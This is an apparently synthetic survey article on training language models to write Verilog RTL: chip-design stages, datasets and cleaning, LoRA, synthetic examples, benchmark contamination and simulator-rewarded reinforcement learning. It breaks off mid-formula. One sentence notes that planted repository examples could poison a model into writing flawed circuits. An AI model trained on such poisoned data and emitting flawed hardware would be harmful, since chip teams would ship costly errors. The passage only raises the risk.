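# Fine-tuning language models on Verilog and the limits of learned chip-design automation

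## How a chip is designed and what Verilog describes

Verilog is a hardware description language, which engineers use to describe a digital circuit so that software can simulate it and turn it into a physical chip. Prabhu Goel, Phil Moorby and Chi-Lai Huang created it in 1983 and 1984. Its extended successor, SystemVerilog, has included all of Verilog since 2009 and is now the usual choice for new designs. The programs that simulate, check and translate this code and lay out the chip are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for them. Because Verilog is text, a language model can learn to write it, and researchers have trained many models to do so in recent years. Others have applied machine learning to the work of EDA tools, such as choosing a position on the chip for every gate.

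### From specification to layout

Chip design begins with a specification. According to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), this usually consists of text documents, slides and design notes that set out functions, performance targets and assumptions. People write it from market requirements and experience with the previous chip. They also set targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which conflict because a faster circuit usually takes more area and uses more power.

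*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes thirteen stages of chip development, from first planning to volume production. At the architecture stage, architects turn the specification into a plan by choosing the instruction set, sizing the memories and buses, and dividing the chip into blocks, each with its own area budget. Simulations help them compare options, and AI-driven search has begun to speed up the comparison. This stage produces a set of block diagrams and a rough floor plan.

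Design engineers then write each block as code at the register-transfer level, or RTL. A register is a row of flip-flops, and a flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit. All the flip-flops in a block take in new values on the tick of a shared clock. Between ticks, logic gates without any memory compute the next values from the stored ones. RTL code describes the registers and the logic between them. People have traditionally written this code by hand, though not all of it is new for each chip. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large chips is custom in-house work, and the rest consists of licensed or reused blocks.

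In the next stage, functional verification, engineers show that the RTL behaves as the specification requires. They write more code, called a testbench. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes how a testbench generates inputs, drives the design with them in simulation, and checks the observed behaviour against the expected results. The simulator is an EDA tool and runs unattended, often on millions of random inputs within limits that the engineers set. Formal verification tools prove that a property holds for every possible input, but they run out of capacity on large designs. Engineers still decide what to test and find out why a test failed. Verification, including simulation runs, takes up about half of a project's time. The stage ends when the team freezes the RTL.

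From here on, software does most of the work, while engineers set the constraints and read the reports. Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them, using a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of small gates. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the tool first translates the RTL into an intermediate form, such as a graph made only of AND gates and inverters, then restructures the graph to shorten the longest chains of gates, and finally maps the result onto cells from the library. A library for the newest processes holds tens of thousands of cells, with the same gate in several strengths, so the number of possible netlists is enormous. A separate tool, the equivalence checker, then proves that the netlist computes the same function as the RTL.

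Place and route turns the netlist into a physical layout. Engineers first use software tools to help position the large memories and blocks. The software then places millions of cells, keeping wires short and avoiding crowding where possible. It builds the tree of wires that carries the clock signal to all flip-flops at nearly the same instant, and it routes the remaining connections through 10 to 19 layers of metal.

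The finished layout must pass a series of checks before manufacturing. Static timing analysis adds up the gate and wire delays along every path from one flip-flop to the next. A signal must arrive and hold steady for a short set-up time before the next clock tick, so the slowest path limits the clock speed. If that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, a 5 GHz clock leaves no margin. The analysis covers chips that come out of manufacturing slow or fast, at high and low voltages and temperatures. Other tools check that the layout matches the netlist and follows the factory's design rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. EDA software runs these checks, but engineers may have to go back to the RTL to fix a failure.

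Tape-out is when the company sends the layout to the factory as a GDSII file. The factory uses the file to make masks, the stencils that print each layer onto silicon, and the first chips typically come back 8 to 12 weeks later.

### What a design costs, and what an error costs

Published cost estimates for a leading-edge chip design differ by a factor of two or more. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that a design takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. They work for Verkor, which builds an AI agent to reduce that cost. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated in 2018 that a chip on the 5-nanometre manufacturing process would cost $542.2 million. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* accepts the order of magnitude but suggests a figure nearer $280 million, because IBS had steeply cut its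 estimates for older processes as they matured and because no design starts from scratch.

IBS later estimated that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip would cost $725 million to design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, about $314 million of that goes on software and $154 million on verification. If the split is roughly right, writing RTL accounts for only part of the remaining $257 million, and most of the cost would remain even if a machine wrote perfect RTL for free.

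An error that survives until tape-out is expensive because engineers can't patch a finished chip the way they patch software. Firmware can work around some faults, but to fix the others the team must change the design, repeat at least part of the verification, pay for new masks and wait for the factory again. Wong and colleagues write that one advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, that the delay lasts months, and that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives the example of Intel's Ice Lake server processor, which first powered on in December 2018, needed many revisions, and reached the market in April 2021.

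Such revisions are the norm. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens, which sells verification software, reports 320 participants from chip projects. The sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which are harder to get right than most chips.

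### A counter in Verilog

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, use a small counter as one of their examples. It counts from 0 to 9, one step per clock tick, and then starts again at 0. In its correct form it looks like this:

```verilog
module bcd(input clk, rst, output reg [3:0] cnt);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst)           cnt <= 0;
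    else if (cnt == 9) cnt <= 0;
    else               cnt <= cnt + 1;
endmodule
```

The first line names the module, Verilog's unit of design, and lists its inputs, the clock `clk` and a reset signal `rst`, and its output, `cnt`. The notation `[3:0]` makes `cnt` four bits wide, enough for values up to 15, and `reg` lets the code below assign to it. The second line makes the code that follows take effect each time the clock rises from 0 to 1. The count then becomes 0 if `rst` is 1 or the count is already 9, and otherwise goes up by one. The last line closes the module.

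A synthesis tool turns the three middle lines into circuits that sit side by side and work all the time: four flip-flops that hold `cnt`, an adder that produces `cnt + 1`, a comparator that detects 9, and selector gates that pass one of the results to the flip-flops. A Python programmer would read the same lines as steps that a processor carries out in order, but the adder produces its result even when the count is 9 and nothing uses it.

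Suppose the module also contained a second register, `prev`, and the line `always @(posedge clk) prev <= cnt;`. When the count goes from 4 to 5, `prev` becomes 4, because both registers take in values computed before the tick and change together. The non-blocking assignment, `<=`, produces this behavior. The plain `=` takes effect at once, as in C. If both blocks used `=`, `prev` could end up as 4 or 5, depending on which block the simulator ran first. This is the reason for the convention, which Liu and colleagues list among the rules of the language, of using `<=` for clocked registers and `=` for logic without memory.

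Time in such code is measured in clock ticks, not seconds. The counter holds each digit for one tick and completes a full round in ten, which takes ten nanoseconds at 1 GHz and ten seconds at 1 Hz. A correct number that arrives one tick late causes an error, because the neighbouring circuit has already read the wire.

Some Verilog also runs in a simulator but can never become a circuit. Verilog's creators intended it to describe and simulate hardware, and tools that automatically synthesize circuits from part of the language came later. A testbench for the counter would use constructs outside that part, such as an `initial` block to set things up once, a `#5` delay to flip the clock every five time units, and `$display` to print the result. No gate corresponds to "wait five units" or "print", so these constructs don't belong in the design itself.

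Language models sometimes write Verilog that cannot be turned into hardware. Fu, Karri and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, ran 32 models five times each on 202 Verilog tasks and found 195 designs that a Verilog parser accepted but the synthesis tool Yosys rejected. About a fifth of the faults were constructs with no hardware equivalent, such as loops without a fixed bound, and another 7% were simulation commands like `$display`. The 195 designs are a small share of the 32,320 attempts, but simulation alone does not expose such faults.

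### Language models, fine-tuning and pass@k

A language model is a neural network, in practice a function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast collection of text and program code and adjust the numbers so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same process works for Verilog because a Verilog module is also a sequence of tokens. Developers normally follow pre-training with further rounds of training that teach the model to follow instructions.

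Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on data from one domain. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Models trained from scratch on the same Python eventually did as well, though they learned more slowly. Chen and colleagues suspected that earlier training gave no lasting advantage because the Python dataset was so large. Verilog is far scarcer online than Python, so earlier training on other text and code probably matters more. A model fine-tuned for RTL is specialised, unlike general models such as the large commercial ones.

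The usual score for generated code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem passes the test. One could generate k answers and look, but the result would swing widely from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of answers per problem, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the counter and three pass. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 selections, of which C(7, 5) = 21 consist of failures only, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 1 the formula gives 0.3, the plain success rate. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, and on average it comes out too low. A benchmark reports the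 mean over all its problems.

A high pass@k with a large k is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are correct. With 100 tries per problem, a variant of Codex produced at least one correct answer for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose a single answer without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of them. For Verilog, the test is normally a testbench, and passing it shows only that the module behaved correctly on the inputs the testbench supplied.

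Can a language model write correct RTL for a design larger than a counter? If it can, how can engineers be sure the code is correct before paying to have the masks made? Can learned methods replace the synthesis, placement and routing tools, which already work without a language model?

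## Training a language model on Verilog

Developers rarely train a Verilog model from scratch and instead fine-tune one that already handles English and ordinary program code. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, reviewed 102 papers and found 34 models made this way, 28 of which started from a model built for programming. The training methods are similar, and the reviewers judge that data quality matters more than how the model is updated.

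### From templates to real code

Pearce, Tan and Karri made the first attempt in *DAVE* (2020). They fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 345 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to turn English sentences into Verilog. The Verilog on the web was too uneven for their purpose, so they wrote a program to generate roughly 100,000 training examples. For each example, the program picked a task, such as a register with a reset signal, and one of a few dozen templates that paired English with Verilog. It then filled in the names and operators in both languages, so that an "or" in the English became `|` in the code.

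On new tasks, 94.8% of DAVE's answers were correct, meaning they matched the program's answers character for character, apart from spaces. Pearce and colleagues also held some templates back from training. On five of the six plainly worded ones, at least 95% of the answers matched, but on the sixth, which asked for a circuit that outputs a repeating sequence, only 143 of 200 did. All the tasks were a few lines long, and people describe circuits in far more ways than a few dozen templates can cover.

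Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, trained models on code that people had written for their own purposes. They searched a snapshot of 2.8 million GitHub repositories, kept about 50,000 Verilog files, and added text from 70 textbooks. The resulting dataset was 400 megabytes, about a four-hundredth the size of the Python dataset used to train Codex. They fine-tuned five models on it, and the largest, with 16 billion parameters, later became known as VeriGen.

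The test consisted of 17 exercises, from a single wire to small state machines. Before fine-tuning, 11.9% of the models' answers compiled and 1.1% passed the testbench. Afterwards, 64.6% compiled and 27.0% passed. The best of the five models, CodeGen-16B, had a pass rate of 41.9%, against 35.4% for OpenAI's commercial Codex model of the time. These scores are now out of date, but the jump from 1.1% shows how little Verilog the open models had learned in their original training. The textbooks added only 1.4 points. On an exercise that asked for a circuit matching a truth table, none of CodeGen-16B's 540 attempts passed, and Thakur and colleagues suspected that the training files were not varied enough.

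### Cleaning the code

Raw code from the web contains copies, fragments and files that were never meant to become hardware. In *VerilogDB*, Calzada, Ibnat and colleagues (2025) recorded how much each cleaning step removed. They downloaded about 30 gigabytes from GitHub, along with smaller amounts from university courses and OpenCores, an archive of open hardware designs. The first filter used names and keywords to remove testbenches, simulation files and netlists, which left about 2 gigabytes containing 72,600 modules.

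The next step removed exact duplicates by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of each file's contents, and keeping one file per hash. This cut the data by 12.5%. The free simulator Icarus Verilog then checked the syntax, and 63% of the remaining data passed. Of that, 69% passed synthesis with Yosys. The files that failed synthesis were valid Verilog, but they contained delays or other constructs with no hardware equivalent, or they referred to missing modules. The pipeline kept 20,392 modules, 28% of those that entered it.

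Fingerprints miss near-copies, because a single changed comment produces a different hash. A common remedy is to treat each file as a set of tokens and compute the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two files is the number of distinct tokens they share, divided by the number that occur in either. If a file has 20 distinct tokens and a copy renames one of them, the two share 19 out of 21, and J is 0.905. The PyraNet dataset excludes a file when its similarity to another exceeds 0.9, so this copy narrowly qualifies for removal. With 100,000 files, there are about five billion pairs to compare. Thakur and colleagues therefore used MinHash, as did the later CodeV paper. This method reduces each file to a short list of numbers (128 for CodeV), and the share of positions at which two lists agree estimates J.

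None of these steps shows that a module does what its author intended. *VeriCoder* (2025) points out that much of the RTL gathered from repositories has never been checked for this. The code is also simple. In VerilogDB, the median module has 28 lines, and 46% of the modules are basic building blocks such as adders and multiplexers (circuits that select one of several inputs).

### Continued pretraining

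Developers can train on cleaned code without adding any descriptions. Continued pretraining repeats the original procedure on the new text x₁, x₂, … and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the next-token loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For each position t, p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the counter's line `cnt <= cnt + 1`, for example, the final `1` adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The training program computes which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all a little, and goes on to the next batch of text.

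For *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), the chip company NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a further 24.1 billion tokens. About nine tenths of the tokens came from internal material that outsiders do not have, including RTL, testbenches, specifications and bug reports. The rest came from Wikipedia and GitHub, to preserve the models' general abilities. Training the largest model took 20,500 GPU-hours, 1.2% of the compute used for its original training.

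The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, strongly affected the results. With a rate 60 times higher, the smallest model improved slightly at coding, but its average score on questions about chip design fell from 49.8% to 25.5%. Training on the new data had overwritten abilities the model needed to use that data.

ChipNeMo's 70-billion-parameter model learned more about NVIDIA's own designs but got worse at writing Verilog. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the designs rose from 52.3% to 76.6%, while GPT-4 scored 58.4%. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) tests Verilog with 156 exercises from the teaching website HDLBits. Given descriptions written by people, the 13-billion-parameter model improved from 9.0% to 22.4%, but the larger model dropped from 30.8% to 27.6%. The data mix may be part of the reason. Design files made up 47% of the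 collected text, but NVIDIA's team cut their share of the training to about a quarter in favour of documentation. The team wanted an assistant that answers engineers' questions, writes scripts for EDA tools and summarises bug reports. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, still listed ChipNeMo among the company's in-house AI tools in a talk in March 2026, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

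### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

A model trained only to continue text may answer a request for a counter with more requests. Supervised fine-tuning therefore uses pairs of a description x and the code y that implements it. For the counter, x could be "Write a module `bcd` with inputs `clk` and `rst` that counts from 0 to 9 and starts again", and y would be the six lines of Verilog. Public code rarely comes with such descriptions, so developers have a language model write them. Calzada and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to describe each module in 40 words or less, and added the names and widths of the inputs and outputs. Some of the descriptions were wrong, and others were so vague that a model trained on them would learn to add details nobody asked for.

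The loss is the same as before, except that the sum runs over the tokens of the code and leaves out those of the description:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The model thus learns to answer requests rather than write them. This stage is short, taking 840 GPU-hours for the largest ChipNeMo model.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. The parameters of CodeGen-16B occupy 30 gigabytes, but Thakur and colleagues needed about 250 to fine-tune it, since the training program also stores several further numbers for every parameter that it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, avoids most of this. It freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, and for each matrix W that LoRA adapts, the model uses

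W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A.

Suppose W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, which here is 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 0.78% of the original matrix. After training, developers can add the product BA to W once, so the model runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

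This saving restricts training, because a correction of rank 16 can change W in at most 16 independent directions. Yang and colleagues conclude that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning when the description–code pairs are good. ChipNeMo reports that in continued pretraining, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA did much worse on chip-design questions than one trained in full, and that making the correction eight times larger helped only a little. The two findings are compatible if a small correction is enough to teach a model a style of answer but not to store the contents of billions of tokens.

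### Synthetic examples

Because so little public Verilog was available, developers began using language models to write training examples. The table shows five systems from 2024 and 2025, with the sizes and base models that Yang and colleagues list. A suffix such as 7B means seven billion parameters.

| System | Training examples | Base models | Origin or treatment of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
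| RTLCoder | 27,000 | Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | GPT-3.5 wrote both description and code |
| CodeV | 165,000 | DeepSeek-Coder, CodeQwen and others | Code from GitHub, with generated descriptions |
| PyraNet | 692,000 | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder | Sorted into six layers by quality |
| CraftRTL | 80,000 | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2 | Language models, and programs that build correct answers |
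| ScaleRTL | 62,000 | A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | DeepSeek-R1 wrote long reasoning traces |

RTLCoder used GPT-3.5 to turn 350 keywords from more than ten categories of circuit into design tasks, vary those tasks to produce more, and write a solution for each. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the resulting pairs raised its pass@1 on VerilogEval by 11.4 points. CodeV kept human-written code and generated only the descriptions, and gained 22.8 points with the same base model and benchmark. Human-written code may be better training data, but CodeV also had six times as many examples, and Yang and colleagues warn that changing the prompt alone can move such scores by 5 to 15 points. Both gains are over a small model from 2023 that current models have long surpassed.

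*OriGen* (Cui, 2024) used Claude 3 Haiku to describe existing open-source modules and then write new code from those descriptions, keeping only the code that compiled. The model trained on this code beat GPT-4 Turbo on VerilogEval's human-written descriptions, a notable result in 2024 for a model with seven billion parameters.

PyraNet trains on a large dataset of uneven quality. It uses GPT-4o-mini to grade the code from 0 to 20 for style and efficiency, sorts the examples into six layers, and multiplies each example's loss by its layer's weight, so that clean modules change the parameters more than sloppy ones. This raised CodeLlama-7B's score by 3.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, much less than RTLCoder and CodeV had gained from their training data.

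A compiler catches a missing semicolon but not a counter that stops at the wrong value. VeriCoder therefore uses GPT-4o-mini to write a small test for every example, run it, and revise the example until the test passes. Yang and colleagues report that when engineers checked the results, 92% of the code was functionally correct. However, the same model writes both the code and the test, so if it misreads the description, the code can pass the test even though both are wrong. VeriThoughts, another dataset, instead uses formal equivalence checking against a reference design. Only three of the 34 training datasets in the review come with testbenches.

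For some kinds of task, developers can avoid the problem by using an ordinary program instead of a language model to produce the question and answer together. *RTLuminate* (2026) credits CraftRTL with introducing such correct-by-construction data for Verilog. This approach suits tasks specified by a table or a drawing, the kind VeriGen had failed on.

A truth table lists the output of a circuit for every combination of inputs. To make an example, a program can fill the output column at random. Say that with inputs `a` and `b` the output `y` is 1 only in the rows 0,1 and 1,0. The program prints the table as the question. It then writes one AND term for every row that ends in 1 and joins the terms with OR:

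```verilog
assign y = (~a & b) | (a & ~b);
```

No one needs to test this line, because the rule that produced it is always right.

In a state diagram, circles represent a circuit's possible states and arrows represent the transitions between them. The program chooses how many states to use, then picks a random next state for each combination of state and input value. Each arrow becomes one line of the question and one branch of a Verilog `case` statement in the answer.

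For waveforms, which plot signals over time, the program instead starts from a circuit whose code it already has, computes the signals for a series of inputs, and prints them. The model then has to recover the circuit from them. The problem is fair only if the waveform determines the answer. Four time steps can cover every case for a circuit with two inputs and no memory, but two circuits with registers may behave identically for a hundred clock cycles and differ on the next.

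CraftRTL also trains models to repair faulty code. Calzada and colleagues call the approach promising but see little evidence that it helps with complex control logic or designs with several modules. The method has this limit because a program can build correct examples only for tasks that follow a fixed rule.

ScaleRTL addresses harder tasks by including the reasoning behind each answer in its training data. It used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to work through specifications at length before writing the code, and kept the whole text. The 62,000 examples contain 3.5 billion tokens, an average of about 56,000 each, for modules that may be only a few dozen lines long. The loss stays the same, but y now includes the reasoning, so the fine-tuned model also reasons at length before it writes any Verilog, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Yang and colleagues find substantial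 gains in all the studies that used such reasoning traces. VeriThoughts, with 20,000 examples, improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13 points on VerilogEval. Several teams then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts pass a check.

### Secrecy, copying and leaked test problems

The best Verilog belongs to companies that do not publish it. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, note that RTL is a small fraction of the code on GitHub and that much design knowledge never leaves the industry. They could not take realistic problems for their new benchmark from public projects, as makers of software benchmarks do, so they engaged about 35 hardware engineers to write them. NVIDIA's internal design files alone came to 11.9 billion tokens, while VerilogDB's 751 megabytes come to perhaps 250 million, at three characters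 per token. NVIDIA's figure includes netlists and other languages, but the company still has far more to train on than academic researchers do.

Public code may still carry a licence that restricts its use. Thakur and colleagues describe filters for duplicates and length but none for licences, and their textbooks came from an online library. The makers of FreeV screened their files by licence before training a Llama model on them. Yang and colleagues report that this made the model reproduce protected code less often without making its Verilog worse. However, copying is usually measured by text similarity, and a copied module with new names and rearranged logic can score low on that measure while remaining the same circuit.

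Models learn to copy their training text because the next-token loss is lowest when they give that exact text a probability of 1. Every further pass over the same data brings them closer to that point. In an early experiment, the ChipNeMo team trained a model on its 1,430 in-house question–answer pairs for more than one pass, and the model began to repeat answers from them that had nothing to do with the question. A model trained on a company's designs may therefore reveal parts of them to anyone who can use it. Researchers have tried to make models unlearn sensitive examples after training, but it is safer to keep the model as confidential as the designs.

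Copying also distorts test scores. VerilogEval's problems come from a public website, and most training sets come from the public web, so a model may pass by reproducing a solution it was trained on. Synthetic data can have the same problem, because GPT-3.5 may have learned those solutions and reproduced them in the examples it generated. ScaleRTL searched its data for sequences of five tokens that also occur in the benchmark's solutions. VeriLogos removed examples whose overlap with a benchmark problem exceeded 0.5 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. Neither filter covers the base model's training data, which its developers seldom publish.

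Researchers can test a model for signs that it was trained on benchmark problems. VeriContaminated, covered in the review by Yang and colleagues, applies two such methods to Verilog. Min-K% looks at the tokens in a known solution that the model finds least likely. If even these have a high probability, the solution was probably in the training data. CDD has the model answer the same problem many times and measures how similar the answers are, since a memorised solution comes out nearly the same each time. Both methods are less conclusive for Verilog than for longer programs. A two-input multiplexer, for example, has hardly more than one natural implementation, so a competent model will write it confidently and identically whether or not it was trained on the test. The gains of RTLCoder, CodeV and VeriThoughts on VerilogEval may therefore include some memorised answers, and the published scores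 do not show how many. Public repositories also accept code from anyone, so a training set can contain examples that someone planted to make a model write flawed circuits.

Some developers leave the model as it is and supply the code with each request. *DeepV* (Ibnat, Calzada et al., 2025) stores VerilogDB in a searchable index, finds the modules most similar to each request, and adds them to the prompt as examples. This improved GPT-5's results on VerilogEval by nearly 17%, and no training is needed, even when new designs are added to the index. A company could keep its own RTL in such an index and delete it at any time, which it cannot do once a model has been trained on the code. But the retrieved modules go to whoever runs the model, and NVIDIA trained its own model partly to avoid this.

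## Training with simulators and checkers as the reward

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce particular code. Suppose the training set contains the counter from earlier, but the model gives a higher probability to `cnt <= (cnt == 9) ? 0 : cnt + 1;`, which does the same thing in one line. The loss goes up even though the circuit is identical. Reinforcement learning instead scores what the code does. The model writes its own answers, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

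RTL suits this method because compilers, simulators and equivalence checkers can already evaluate it without a person reading the answers. Simulation is also fast, averaging 0.04 seconds per module in *QiMeng-SALV* (2025). Reliable tests are harder to find. *RTLSeek* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public Verilog examples with a testbench at between one thousand and several thousand.

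### One training step of GRPO

Most of the projects below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several answers to the same task, which saves memory, as Wang, Sun and colleagues note in *VeriReason* (2025).

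A step begins with one task, such as the description of the counter. The model writes a group of answers, which differ because it picks tokens at random. The simulator then gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the training program computes the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

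Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some projects divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives 1.62 and −0.54.) If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, so each success changes the model more when successes are rare.

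The program then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of passing answers become more likely and those of failing answers less likely. It does this by maximising the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, the program gains nothing by making a passing answer more than 20% likelier in one step. This limit is useful because eight attempts are weak evidence. GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point.

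If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt was a single character away from working. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts pass, because every reward again equals the mean.

On hard tasks, every attempt fails in most groups. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, for example, all eight attempts will fail in 85% of groups. Developers therefore fine-tune the model first, so that it solves some of the tasks, and then choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Wang and colleagues had their base model try every task eight times and dropped those on which the rewards were nearly all low, nearly all high or nearly all the same, which left 1,892 tasks.

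### CodeV-R1

In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a complete training pipeline of this kind around GitHub code that had no tests. They treated each original module as the reference and wrote a program that generates a testbench for it.

The program first uses Yosys to find the module's inputs and outputs and their widths. If the module has registers, the program also identifies the clock, the clock edge that triggers them, and the reset type. It needs this information because a simulated register has no defined value until something sets it, so a comparison without a proper reset may be meaningless.

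Next, the program feeds the same random inputs to the reference and the generated module. A circuit without memory receives 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. A circuit with a clock runs through 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with a correct reset at the start, then another 100 such sequences with resets at random moments. The program compares the outputs after every change of the clock and fails the module if there is any mismatch. It checks 15 modules per second by running 32 simulations in parallel.

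Zhu and colleagues compared these testbenches with ones written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. When they tested reference modules against themselves, their testbenches wrongly failed 0.3% of the modules, and DeepSeek-V3's failed 7.6%. They then had DeepSeek-V3 plant subtle errors in modules with clocks. Their testbenches caught 65% of the errors, and DeepSeek-V3's caught 40%. Some of the planted changes may not have affected behaviour, but a reward that misses around a third of subtle errors will often reinforce faulty code.

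Zhu and colleagues also used a round trip to catch wrong descriptions. DeepSeek-V3 described each of about 150,000 modules in English, DeepSeek-R1 wrote new Verilog from the description alone, and the testbench compared the result with the original. If the two behave alike, the description probably contains everything that matters. They prove a version of this claim, but only for a round trip that preserves the behaviour with certainty, which a test on random inputs cannot establish.

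They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. In the first, distillation, the model learned from 87,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, including the reasoning. For the second, reinforcement learning, they kept only the roughly 3,100 tasks that had survived the round trip, that two untuned Qwen models had failed, and that the distilled model failed at least once in five attempts. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and passed the testbench, and 0 otherwise.

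This stage used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards a group of answers if all of them pass or all fail, then generates more until the batch is full. As the model improves, more groups pass entirely and are discarded. Zhu and colleagues used the earlier discard rate to decide how many answers to generate, which made training 1.25 times as fast. Reinforcement learning still took about 2,030 of the 2,656 GPU-hours.

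The table gives pass@1 in per cent. RTLLM is a benchmark of design tasks, with 29 in version 1.1 and 50 in version 2.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen model | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2, from specifications | 31.3 | 65.2 | 68.8 |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points on VerilogEval and between 10 and 16 on RTLLM, where the small model then outscored its teacher. However, RTLLM has only 29 tasks, so 15.5 points is a difference of four to five tasks.

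### Credit for partly correct answers

A pass/fail reward gives the same score to a module with one wrong line and a module that does nothing right. Wang and colleagues give 2 points for a correct module and 0 for one with a syntax error. A module that compiles but is incorrect gets 0.1 plus a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its structure resembles the reference. They report first-attempt success rates up to 2.8 times those of the baseline models, though this figure covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together.

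Structural similarity is a poor guide to behaviour, since a counter that restarts after 8 instead of 9 has almost the same structure as the correct one. Dividing by σ makes the problem worse. If all eight attempts fail, two with a similarity of 0.81 and six with 0.80, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, as large as if two attempts had passed, and the model learns to copy the reference's structure.

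*QiMeng-SALV* gives partial credit for behaviour instead. Suppose the counter had a second output, `last`, which should be 1 when the count is 9, and the model got `cnt` right but `last` wrong. The method compares each output with the reference separately, traces `cnt` back through the code, and extracts the lines that produce it. It then pairs these lines with the corresponding lines from an attempt that got `cnt` wrong.

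The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without computing advantages. For a set of tokens S, let Δ(S) be the sum of log(π/π₀), where π is a token's probability under the current model and π₀ its probability before this stage. The loss is

L = −log s(β[Δ(S₊) − Δ(S₋)])

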